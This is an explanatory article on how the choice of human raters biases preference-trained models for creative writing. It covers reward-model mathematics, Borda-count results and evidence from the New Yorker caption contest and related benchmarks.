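# Whose taste a preference-trained model learns: audience bias in human preference data for creative writing

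## How readers' votes become a model's reward

Developers train language models to write jokes, captions, stories and poems partly on preference data, or records of which texts people liked better. Some datasets contain choices between two texts, and others contain ratings of one text at a time. The judgments come from particular groups of people, such as visitors to a magazine's voting page, users of an online forum, graduates of writing programmes and paid crowd workers. When a company uses these votes to tune a model to be funny or to write well, the voters' taste determines what counts as funny or well written for that model. Audience bias is the error that results when the voters' taste differs from that of the intended readers.

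The audience is the people whose taste is at issue, such as a magazine's readers. The rater pool is the people who cast the recorded votes. The pool may be a fair sample of the audience, a small and unrepresentative part of it, or a group with no connection to it.

Creative writing depends on votes more than most tasks do, because nothing else settles which of two pieces is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Anyone can look up who the president of the United States is, but the only way to decide between the poems is to ask readers, and different readers may choose differently.

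### From votes to a score

Developers usually turn the votes into a reward model, a model trained to predict which text its raters would prefer. They take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number for each text, the reward r. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects those numbers to choices:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

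The left side of the formula is the probability that a rater prefers text x to text y. If the two texts have equal rewards, that probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if x's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would change no prediction, and a reward on its own doesn't measure how funny a text is. Solving the formula for the gap converts a win rate p into a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

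Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each vote adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the current rewards assign to the winning text being preferred. The penalty is large for a confident wrong prediction and almost zero for a confident right one. Each vote is represented by a prompt, the preferred text and the rejected text, and the formula does not include who cast it.

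### From a score to a writer

The generator is the language model that writes the text. Developers normally start tuning it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example texts, such as captions that people wrote for cartoons. This teaches the model the form, along with some of the taste of whoever chose the examples.

In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generator produces texts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring texts more likely. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the goal as the average reward minus a penalty equal to β times the distance between the tuned generator's probabilities and the starting model's. The penalty keeps the generator close to the kind of text the reward model scores accurately and discourages it from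 giving the same high-scoring answer repeatedly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that paper introduced, does not need a separate reward model. Under the goal just described, the ideal generator's probability for each text is the text's starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled. Solving for the reward r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the text's tuned probability and its starting probability, plus a constant that cancels when two texts for the same prompt are compared. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression for r in the Bradley–Terry formula. They can then train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, so the raters' choices still determine the result.

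Best-of-N sampling generates N texts and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the generator. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) tried all of these methods on cartoon captions in *Humor in AI*. Every method that uses votes passes on the voters' taste, and tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the generator.

### Where an audience enters

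An audience's taste can enter at four points:

- who writes the candidate texts
- who filters them
- who votes
- how someone combines the votes

In the *New Yorker* caption contest, for example, readers send in captions, the magazine's staff remove unsuitable ones, and visitors to a website rate the rest. Zhang and colleagues average these ratings to make training pairs.

Raters can choose only among the texts they are shown, so the choice of writers and texts limits which preferences their votes can reveal. As Lambert notes, the chosen text in a pair need not be good, only better than the alternative. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) drew passages from old novels on Project Gutenberg, previews of modern Kindle fiction, stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, published poems and workshop stories by expert writers, and added passages by two language models.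 All the texts were cut to 150 words. A rater can show a liking for a style or subject in 150 words, but hardly for a plot, so the study left out narrative arcs.

Filtering before a vote excludes material more completely than voting does. If an editor removes every crude joke, the data contain no votes on crude jokes, and no later count can show how readers would have rated them. Zhang and colleagues filtered after the vote, keeping only pairs of captions whose average ratings were at least three standard deviations apart. This makes the training data cleaner but leaves out pairs with closer ratings.

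Audience bias enters most obviously through the choice of voters, though developers publish little about how they choose them. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Among the questions Lambert lists as open are whether preferences expressed at work carry over to the eventual users, and whether crowd workers follow their instructions or their own values.

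In a pooled dataset each vote counts once, so a reader who votes 500 times has 500 times the weight of a reader who votes once. Theorists often assume this imbalance doesn't exist. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for instance, models a dataset by drawing one rater uniformly at random for every comparison. Lambert reports that many projects also ask raters how much they prefer one text, then keep only which text was chosen and which was rejected, so a strong preference counts the same as a slight one. Meta's Llama 2 team included the margin of preference in its training, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

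Some developers go further and replace a split vote with a single majority label before fitting a model, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes. Chung and colleagues did this with their 60 readers, who agreed with one another only minimally. Their best model predicted 67.7% of the majority's choices, while models fitted to one reader at a time predicted 75.8% of that reader's choices. Because the models were predicting different things, the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of merging votes, but it suggests that a single reader's taste can be easier to learn than the majority's.

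### Two audiences, two captions

In a hypothetical example, readers in audience A prefer caption x to caption y for the same cartoon 70% of the time, while readers in audience B prefer x only 20% of the time.

Audience A prefers caption x to caption y 70% of the time, and audience B prefers it 20% of the time. If audience A supplies 80% of the votes, x wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 of them, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 in favour of x. If the two audiences cast equal numbers of votes, x wins 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 of them, and the gap becomes ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20. The reward model then ranks y first, even though the readers' preferences, the captions and the fitting procedure are unchanged.

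| Share of votes from A | x wins | Reward of x minus reward of y |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

The ranking reverses at a 60% share. A developer who recruits whichever raters are convenient is choosing a row of this table, usually without knowing which one. The mixed rows match neither audience's taste. A gap of 0.41, for example, understates how much audience A likes x and has the wrong sign for audience B.

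Majority labels would make the contrast starker because they record only the winner. They would discard the 40% of votes for y in the first pool and the 45% for x in the evenly split pool.

### One reward for mixed raters

With two captions, pooling votes amounts to a majority vote. The rule is less obvious for real datasets, which hold thousands of texts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked it out in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the day of the week or the criterion the rater had in mind. The hidden context that matters here is the rater's identity, which developers lose when they pool votes anonymously.

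Their theorem states that a single Bradley–Terry reward, fitted to data with hidden context, ranks texts by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. For a set of n texts,

BC(x) = (1/n) × the sum of p(x, y) over all texts y in the set

where p(x, y) is the probability that x beats y when the rater is unknown. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the theorem in plainer terms, with p(x, y) as the fraction of raters who prefer x to y. A text that beats nearly everything has a Borda count near 1, and a text that loses to nearly everything has a count near 0.

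The proof relies on conditions that no real project fully meets. It assumes a finite set of texts and an unlimited number of votes. Each comparison pairs two texts drawn uniformly at random, and the order in which they appear has no effect. The reward model can give each text any reward, independently of the rewards it gives similar texts. If no best fit exists, adding a small penalty on large rewards creates one.

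The theorem holds because, at the best fit, changing one text's reward cannot improve the fit. Leaving the small penalty aside, this happens exactly when the text's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the reward, a text that wins more often on average must have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They also give a version of the theorem that doesn't require uniform sampling, in which the reward ranks a text by its chance of beating one drawn from whatever distribution the candidate texts come from. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the corresponding result for DPO, which trains without a separate reward model.

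The losing candidates can therefore affect how the leading ones rank. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of reader. Readers of the first type value the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and readers of the second type value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response beats the first 50.2% of the time. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats the third only 52% of the time. So the order of the top two depends on how often the third is the opponent, and raising its share of the sampled texts from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse them. Even unlimited votes would not prevent this. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy of an existing text can also shift the rewards of the others. A contest in which hundreds of entrants submit the same pun would be a good place to look for this effect.

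In a second example from Shirali and colleagues, there are three equally common types of reader. One strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average value across readers, and medium ones come last. The Borda count barely puts medium first, because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency of the rule to favour texts that most people find acceptable over texts that divide them. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours the bland over the distinctive, which is a drawback when judging comedy.

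Votes don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and whether this is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so their votes teach the chatbot to leave the subject out. This benefits them a little but harms poorer students a great deal, and the votes don't show that difference. The researchers also caution that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

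Comparisons alone can provably lack the information needed to identify the average strength of preference, so a better fitting procedure cannot guarantee recovering it. The Borda ranking agrees with the average when raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every text. Differences between audiences are likely to break that condition, since two readerships may agree about one joke and disagree about another.

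The Borda result is best treated as an ideal case from which actual reward models depart. A neural network scores all texts with the same parameters, so it cannot set each text's reward independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that a reward model restricted to a simple linear form can rank one text below another even when every rater prefers the first. If each pair of texts is labeled only with the majority's choice, the fitted reward instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks texts by how many others they beat by majority vote.

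Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment with real votes. They used chatbot data in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and tested the resulting reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness votes and 25.1% for the model trained on both. These raters differed in their instructions rather than their taste, and rules other than Borda's could also produce an intermediate figure. But the combined model applied a standard that no rater had been told to use.

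### Random error and audience bias

Random error comes from which readers happened to vote on which pair. In the earlier pool, where audience A supplies 80% of the votes and x wins 60%, the measured win rate will usually fall between 50% and 70% with 100 votes, and between 59% and 61% with 10,000. More generally, as raters and comparisons accumulate, a text's measured Borda score (its wins divided by its appearances) approaches a fixed limit (*Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025).

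The rater pool helps determine that limit. If the intended audience is an even mix of A and B, the right figure for x is 45%, and the extra 9,900 votes have not brought the estimate any closer to it. In practice, they have made things slightly worse, because a developer with 10,000 votes has a narrow interval around the wrong number and so has less reason to doubt it than a developer with 100.

Collecting more votes from the same people reduces random error, but correcting audience bias requires different voters or different weights on the existing votes. In the example, counting each vote from audience B four times would restore the even mix and the 45%. Reweighting works only if the pool includes voters from B, those voters resemble the rest of B, and someone recorded which audience each vote came from.

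Disagreement among raters can serve as a partial warning that their votes reflect different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that output a spread of possible scores for each text instead of a single number. The spread represents hidden context, so collecting more votes won't necessarily eliminate it. In one version of their chatbot experiment, the texts accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness votes alone and 77% with harmlessness votes alone, but only 53% with the two combined. The method detected the mixture without labels identifying it.

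A reward model cannot learn the tastes of people who never voted. A pool of like-minded readers produces orderly data, with high agreement between raters and little spread in the scores. A reward model trained on their votes may also do well on the standard check, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of text pairs on which it picks the text the raters preferred. Developers normally compute pairwise accuracy on votes held back from training, which come from the same pool. To detect audience bias, they need votes from readers outside that pool.

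## Who votes in the New Yorker caption contest and what the votes record

Much of the research on teaching language models to be funny relies on the weekly caption contest in *The New Yorker*, in which the magazine publishes a drawing without a caption and readers send in captions for it. Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of the magazine, introduced the contest as part of an annual cartoon issue, and the magazine's staff judged it at first, according to Macmillan's *How It All Began*.

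In the official weekly contest, editors choose three finalists from the thousands of captions that readers submit, and readers then vote for the funniest (Radev, Stent and colleagues, *Humor in Collective Discourse*, 2016). Separately, visitors to a voting page rate the captions one by one. Zhang and colleagues released those ratings, and researchers use them to train models to judge and write captions.

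### From cartoon to ranking

Each week the magazine receives about 6,000 captions. Editorial staff remove some, and the rest go onto the voting page. Visitors see the cartoon with a caption and rate the caption unfunny, somewhat funny or funny, which count as 1, 2 and 3. A caption's average rating determines its rank. The dataset covers 365 contests, 2.2 million captions and 284 million ratings, or roughly 780,000 ratings per contest and 130 per caption.

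The ratings are spread very unevenly because the software shows promising captions more often. It treats the contest as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to keep playing. A common solution is to average each caption's ratings, add a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as ratings come in, and show the caption with the highest total. New captions are shown because their margins are wide. After enough poor ratings, a caption's total falls below those of the leaders, and the software rarely shows it again.

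Captions in the top 5% have about 821 ratings each, while those in the bottom half have about 85. That gives the top 5% about 90 million ratings in total, nearly as many as the bottom half. In slides about the dataset, Zhang and colleagues report 1,000 to 5,000 ratings for each serious contender and fewer than 100 for each caption unlikely to win.

This method finds the funniest caption efficiently but ranks the weaker ones less reliably. With 85 ratings, two weak captions whose averages differ by 0.1 may easily be in the wrong order. The method also tends to leave some captions with averages that are too low. If a caption's first few raters happen to be harsh, the software stops showing it, so later votes can't correct its average. The software keeps showing an equally good caption whose first raters are generous, and later votes bring its average back down. The maintainers of *NEXT data*,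 a public archive of responses to the contest, therefore consider the votes they collected at random unbiased and those they collected adaptively biased.

Bias here means statistical bias, which is separate from audience bias. Showing every caption equally often would remove the statistical bias, but the ratings would still come from the same visitors.

### What an average rating hides

The average rating is 1.21, so most visitors find most captions unfunny. A caption with that average has between 79% and 90% "unfunny" ratings, depending on how the rest divide between the other two answers. Even the top ten captions in a contest average only 1.82, which is below "somewhat funny".

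A caption averages 1.82 if 82% of visitors find it somewhat funny and 18% find it unfunny, but also if 41% find it funny and 59% find it unfunny. A ranking by averages places these two captions level, although the first mildly amuses most visitors and the second amuses a minority more strongly. A reward model trained on that ranking learns to treat them as equally good.

The three-point scale records a little of how strongly people feel, which a choice between two captions doesn't. But its scoring counts the step from unfunny to somewhat funny as equal to the step from somewhat funny to funny, a convention the voters never endorsed. If "funny" counted as 4 instead of 3, the divisive caption would average 2.23 and the mild one would stay at 1.82.

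### Readers, entrants and voters

The *New Yorker* caption contest involves three groups that only partly overlap: the magazine's readers, the entrants who write captions, and the voters who rate other people's captions on a web page. Researchers often call the voters "readers of *The New Yorker*", but some readers never look at the contest. Voting takes less effort than writing a caption but more patience than glancing at a cartoon. Entrants have an obvious reason to visit the voting page, so they may well be overrepresented among the voters.

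Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the voters' age, sex, education, nationality or politics. A survey of the magazine's subscribers would not fill that gap, even if it described the whole readership accurately, because the voters chose themselves. People who rate dozens of captions in a sitting could differ from the typical subscriber in age, free time or sense of humour. Without figures for the voters themselves, nobody can reweight the votes to match the readership or the general public.

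The size of the dataset doesn't show how many people rated captions either. The 780,000 ratings in an average contest would come from about 15,600 people if each rated 50 captions, or about 3,900 if each rated 200. Many of the same people may also return every week, so the 365 contests could repeatedly record the same group's taste.

The contest's content reveals more about its audience than any record of the voters. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, turned the contest into an early test of machine humour and called it a "narrow slice of humor" from a particular language, region, history and culture. They add that the preferences in their data may favour captions resembling earlier winners or cartoons the magazine has published. Entrants and voters who follow the contest learn what has won before, so the magazine's past choices can influence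 later votes even when no editor takes part.

Radev and colleagues compared a dozen automatic methods to find the features that the funniest captions share. The best predictors were negative sentiment, a focus on people, and lexical centrality, which measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with that of the other entries. The last is a little surprising for a contest in wit, because it suggests that a successful caption often makes a joke that many other entrants also tried, though the finding describes the captions and not the people who liked them.

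### What a caption expects its reader to know

Some captions take hardly any background knowledge to understand. Hessel and colleagues give the example of a cartoon with absurdly large coffee mugs, for which the winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" Readers only need to know that people put cow's milk in coffee.

Others depend on a good deal of local knowledge. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), a study of training models for creative association, includes a pair of captions for a cartoon in which a man hands a woman a hot dog outside a pyramid, with a vendor at the top. The first caption is "I'll admit, the grill marks really could pass for hieroglyphs," and the second is "Of course it's kosher -- who do you think built this place?" The first requires only a rough idea of Egyptian writing. To understand the second, a reader has to know that kosher food follows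 Jewish dietary law, that American vendors sell kosher hot dogs, and that a popular belief, loosely based on the Book of Exodus, credits enslaved Israelites with building the pyramids. Readers without that knowledge will probably choose the first caption, whatever their sense of humour.

*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) uses another caption, "Unfortunately, the co-pay is an arm and a leg," as a wrong answer for a cartoon set on an aeroplane. A co-pay is the part of a medical bill that an American insurer leaves the patient to pay. Readers in countries with free health care can understand the pun once someone explains it, but people rarely laugh at a joke that has to be explained.

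Models have the same difficulty. Vural and colleagues describe a cartoon that alludes to Superman, where one version of their model read the word "plane" as a pun and missed the reference. After further training, the model mentioned popular culture but made up a visual clue to support its reading, and it still couldn't explain the joke. A vote for a caption that relies on such a reference records that the voter both recognised the reference and enjoyed the caption.

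### How well outsiders reproduce the ranking

If the votes record the taste of a particular group, people outside that group should have some trouble predicting them. Hessel and colleagues ran an early version of this test, using 704 cartoons from 14 years of contests. In their ranking task, a judge sees a successful and an unsuccessful caption for the same cartoon and tries to pick the successful one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They first removed obviously poor entries to keep the task from being too easy.

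The researchers measured accuracy separately for captions the editors had chosen as finalists and captions the online crowd had rated highly but the editors had passed over. Two of the researchers and a third person familiar with the project identified the crowd's favourites 83.7% of the time but the editors' only 64.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4, given a written description of each cartoon and five worked examples, identified the crowd's favourites 73.3% of the time and the editors' 68.2%.

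A smaller language model that saw the captions but not the cartoons scored 64.5% on the editors' choices, about the same as the three people who could see the drawings. The editors' preferences must therefore be partly detectable from the wording, perhaps because they favour a house style. The same model scored only 59.4% on the crowd's favourites.

Zhang and colleagues set a harder test by pairing a top-ten caption with one from around rank 1,000. In a field of 6,000, the lower caption is still in the top fifth, so both are usually competent jokes. Workers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, picked the higher-ranking caption about 61% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4 Turbo.

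A randomly chosen *New Yorker* voter would often disagree with the contest's ranking, because the ranking averages the votes of people who disagree with one another. The 61% figure therefore doesn't by itself show that ordinary people have different taste from the voters. It would help to know how well individual voters would do on the same test.

The average ratings allow a rough estimate of how often a single voter would agree with the ranking. Take a top-ten caption that averages 1.82 and an ordinary one that averages 1.21. If a voter's ratings of the two are independent and a coin toss settles ties, the voter would agree with the ranking between 64% and 81% of the time, depending on how the ratings divide among the three answers. Real voters would probably agree more often, because they would break some ties in favour of the more popular caption. They would agree less often if the second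 caption were ranked 1,000th, because a caption at that rank is normally better than an ordinary one. A worker who had exactly the voters' taste and gave an honest personal opinion might therefore score not much above 61%.

### Taste, attention and context

The workers may still score lower than the voters themselves would. Such a shortfall would have three likely causes, with different consequences for anyone training a model.

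Workers with different taste would have understood both captions but preferred the one the voters did not, which would make the contest votes a poor guide to what those workers' own social circles find funny. Inattentive workers would have clicked without reading, as people paid by the task sometimes do. If attentive workers matched GPT-4 Turbo's 67%, random answers to about 35% of the questions would lower the overall score to the observed 61%. Workers who lacked context would have read carefully but missed the reference, and they might agree with the voters if they understood it.

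Later results from Vural and colleagues help to separate these possibilities, though they come from different people. The researchers gave four tests to 21 non-experts and to one professional with long experience of the contest. Hessel and colleagues devised two of the tests, one for matching and one for ranking. In the matching test, a judge picks a cartoon's caption from five options, four of which were finalists for other cartoons. The other two tests use harder pairs that Zhou and others assembled in 2025.

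| Judge | Matching (guessing: 20%) | Ranking (guessing: 50%) | Top ten or rank 1,000–1,009 (guessing: 50%) | Rank 30–39 or 300–309 (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert captionist | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 21 non-experts | 53.0% | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 83.3% | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Vural and colleagues' largest model | 69.3% | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |

The matching column is the most informative about the non-experts because matching has a right answer that doesn't depend on taste. Only one of the captions was written for the drawing. The 21 non-experts chose it 53% of the time, while the three people in Hessel and colleagues' study scored 94%. The two groups may have seen different cartoons, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 41 points. Many of the non-experts evidently did not see how the caption fitted the picture, either because they lacked the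 background or weren't trying hard enough. When a group does poorly on matching, its disagreement with the voters is weak evidence of a difference in taste.

Inattention alone doesn't explain the non-experts' results well. Random clicking would score about 50% on both the ranking test and the top-ten pairs, but they scored 65.6% on the ranking test, which was easier, and 54.7% on the top-ten pairs. Vural and colleagues conclude that the contest requires long familiarity with its humour. That fits the matching and ranking columns but not the other two. Despite great familiarity with the contest, the expert scored 60% on the top-ten pairs, roughly level with Zhang and colleagues' Prolific workers, and 40% on the closest pairs, which is worse than guessing.

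The researchers attribute the expert's low scores to a known split between editors, who value originality and craft, and the crowd, which prefers jokes that more people can get. That would be a real difference in taste, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one person who answered a subset of the questions. The expert's perfect scores are also uncertain evidence, because the tests use finalists that the magazine had published, and a professional who has followed the contest for years may remember some of them.

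The Prolific workers' 61% is best read as the result of several causes, and the voters' disagreements with one another may account for much of the distance from 100%. Two further experiments would help separate the causes. If workers gave consistent answers and agreed with one another on captions the voters disliked, different taste would be the likely cause, because random clicking produces no such agreement. If a short note on the cartoon's references brought the workers' choices closer to the voters', they had probably been missing context. Hessel and colleagues have already collected suitable material, including links to relevant Wikipedia articles for each cartoon and written explanations of 651 jokes.

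Such notes could supply facts but might not convey the voters' standards. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained directly on people's choices with models given only written criteria and simple computed measures. Its 42 prediction tasks covered seven fields, including humour and fiction, but excluded the caption contest because they used only text. The written criteria left more of the shared preference unexplained when it came from community votes than when it came from curators' selections. The unexplained part also tended to grow with the number of people judging. Criteria worked better for humour as a whole than for fiction, so explaining jokes to outsiders could still help. But a large crowd of voters may share a preference that none of them could write down as instructions for a worker on Prolific.

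### The editor's 94%

Zhang and colleagues also tested the magazine's former cartoon editor, who identified the higher-ranking captions 94% of the time when comparing groups of ten. The workers' 61% is for single pairs, so the gap between the two figures doesn't by itself show that the editor's expertise made the difference.

Groups of captions are much easier to compare than single captions, because a judge's errors on individual captions tend to cancel out. If a judge's impression of each caption equals its true quality plus an independent random error that follows a bell curve, and the judge compares the two groups' average impressions, then using ten captions on each side instead of one leaves the gap in quality unchanged but divides the typical error by the square root of ten, about 3.2. A judge who is right on 61% of single pairs would then be right on about 81% of group comparisons.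 GPT-4 Turbo, which is right on 67% of pairs, would reach about 92%. A judge who is right on 94% of group comparisons would be right on about 69% of pairs.

The real errors will not be fully independent. A judge who misunderstands the drawing, for instance, may misjudge all ten captions, so averaging would help less than calculated. Even so, the format of the test could explain most of the apparent gap between the workers and the editor. The expert in Vural and colleagues' study, who judged single pairs, scored 60%.

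The editor's sense of what is funny is also not independent of the voters'. Mankoff introduced the contest and, as cartoon editor, helped to form the taste of the people who follow it. He also co-wrote a 2017 paper on the kind of algorithm that selects captions for voters, as well as all three studies that tested people on the contest, by Hessel and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Vural and colleagues. His high score shows that someone who knows the contest well can predict its voters when the question is easy enough, but because he and the voters learned from the same cartoons, it can't show that the voters recognised a quality any discerning reader would see.

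### Harder tests and newer models

Hessel and colleagues' ranking task is now mainly of historical interest, because their strongest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and models have changed a great deal since. In Vural and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on captionists' reasoning and the contest's preferences reached 76.1% on that task, ahead of o3 at 62.9%. On the top-ten pairs, o3 was ahead, at 69.1% to the trained model's 62.6%. No system did much better than guessing on captions from ranks 30–39 and 300–309. The voters' averages may be so close at those ranks that there is little agreement to predict.

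*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* includes a harder version of this task. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) published this collection of difficult reasoning tasks because the best models were scoring above 90% on its predecessor. In the caption task, a model has to pick the best of ten real captions for a cartoon, so random guessing would score 10% on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23%, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 20% and OpenAI's o3-mini 16%.

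Those scores are far below the 67% on pairs, and the format again accounts for much of the difference. Under the same assumptions as before, and with the other nine captions equal in quality to one another, a judge who is right on 67% of pairs would pick the best of ten about 23% of the time. GPT-4o's result is roughly what one would expect from GPT-4 Turbo's score on pairs.

The ten-caption scores date from early 2025 and don't show what current models can do. For the benchmark as a whole, the leaderboard site LLM Stats lists a newer score of 74.4% for Google's Gemma 4 31B, far above the best averages of early 2025. That score combines captions with many other kinds of reasoning, most of which have a correct answer that better reasoning can reach. On the caption task, the correct answer is the joke the contest's voters preferred, so a model can reason well about a cartoon and still choose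 a different one.

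## The view that the readers who voted are a sound target

Some researchers think that when a model and the voters in a caption contest prefer different captions, the model lacks knowledge that the votes can supply. They want the model to learn the taste of a defined group from that group's votes, whether or not anyone else shares that taste.

### The case for a crowd's own votes

Writers and cartoonists usually work for particular readers, and a joke that delights readers of a children's comic may not amuse readers of *The New Yorker*, without being a bad joke. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) include tailoring jokes to an audience among the skills of a humour expert, along with interpreting the drawing and understanding the caption. If being funny always means being funny to someone, a developer has to choose an audience, and that audience's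 votes are the most direct record of what it likes.

Readers' votes and similar judgments are plentiful. Spangher and colleagues assembled 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts from existing upvotes, prizes, editors' selections and other verdicts. They compare this approach to how people learn a field's standards by watching which work is rewarded. Readers who vote on a forum also chose to be there, whereas paid crowd workers read what an employer assigns them.

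Votes also make the target measurable, because a developer can check a model against votes held back from training. A developer who wanted to check for literary merit would first have to decide whose judgment counts.

The main alternative is to have a model apply written criteria. Spangher and colleagues compared the two approaches on data that included r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where some users post story ideas and others write the stories. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing gives 0.5. Eight written criteria reached 0.607 and 144 reached 0.665, and the researchers estimate that adding more would make almost no difference. A model trained on the stories and their votes reached 0.79, though part of its lead came from clues unrelated to good writing. Correcting for about 70 of these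 clues lowered its score towards 0.73, still well above the score for the written criteria.

The difference also affects which story a model picks. Given a group of stories from the forum, the vote-trained model was about 6 percentage points more likely than the model using written criteria to choose one that readers had favoured (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 points).

The argument is weaker for jokes. On the forum r/Jokes, written criteria captured about 85% of the preference that the researchers could predict, but one of the strongest criteria was "virality/shareability", which is more a guess at what readers will like than a standard of comedy.

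### Teaching a model the caption voters' taste

Zhou and colleagues applied this view to 379 cartoons from the *New Yorker* contest, using 279 for training and 100 for testing. They made 5,580 training pairs, 20 from each training cartoon. Ten paired a top-ten caption with one ranked 1,000–1,009, and the other ten were closer in rank, pairing a caption ranked 30–39 with one ranked 300–309.

They first tried to rule out simpler reasons for the mistakes made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model worked from a written description of each cartoon, and 89 of the 379 machine-written descriptions contained errors. The description of the pyramid cartoon, for instance, included two tourists looking at a map but no hot dog, so the caption about grill marks made no sense. Correcting the errors raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the wider pairs from 70% to 73%.

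They then added written explanations of why each caption was funny. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of the explanations by another OpenAI model, o1-preview, captured the joke. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 76% with o1-preview's explanations but fell to 71% with its own.

GPT-4o now had a good description of the cartoon and usually a good explanation of both jokes, but it still chose the wrong caption in about a quarter of the pairs. The researchers concluded that it mainly lacked information about the audience, and they tried two ways of providing it.

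The simpler method was persona prompting. The eleven prompts included instructions to judge as the magazine's audience or its editors would, as Bob Mankoff, or as a white female lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York City reading the magazine. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4o scored 73.5% with no persona and 76.5% with the best one, the lawyer.

That gain is too small to mean much. The computer-science student persona, which also scored 73.5%, agreed with the other personas on 88% of pairs. At that rate it would differ from the lawyer on about 24 of the 200 pairs, and the lawyer's three-point lead would mean it was right on 15 of those and wrong on nine. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 15% of the time, and the lawyer was the best of eleven attempts.

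Results for other models varied more. On the sample, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose from 47% to 61.5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 74% with a male lawyer persona, while o3-mini did worse with every persona than with none. On the full test set, Claude scored only 65.8% with its best persona, and Gemini dropped to 51.8%. Scores from the 200-pair sample are evidently a poor guide to which persona works.

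Zhou and colleagues take the similar answers from very different personas as a sign that language models capture group preferences poorly. The personas may also have been unlike the contest's voters. Without figures on who voted, a persona such as a lawyer in her fifties is a guess, and a model could imitate it perfectly and still not match the voters' preferences.

The second way was to fine-tune GPT-4o on the 5,580 pairs to predict the voters' choice from the two captions, their explanations and the corrected description. This worked far better than any persona.

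| Judge | Top ten or rank 1,000–1,009 | Rank 30–39 or 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

These figures come from the published paper. In an earlier preprint, Zhou and colleagues tested nine personas and reported 82.4% and 63.2% for the fine-tuned model and 67.3% and 53.9% for the prompted one. They wrote in the preprint's results table that the model beat the best human expert, but in its text they wrote that the model fell slightly short of Mankoff, who had the best score. In the published table they claim only that the model beat several experts, which agrees with the text.

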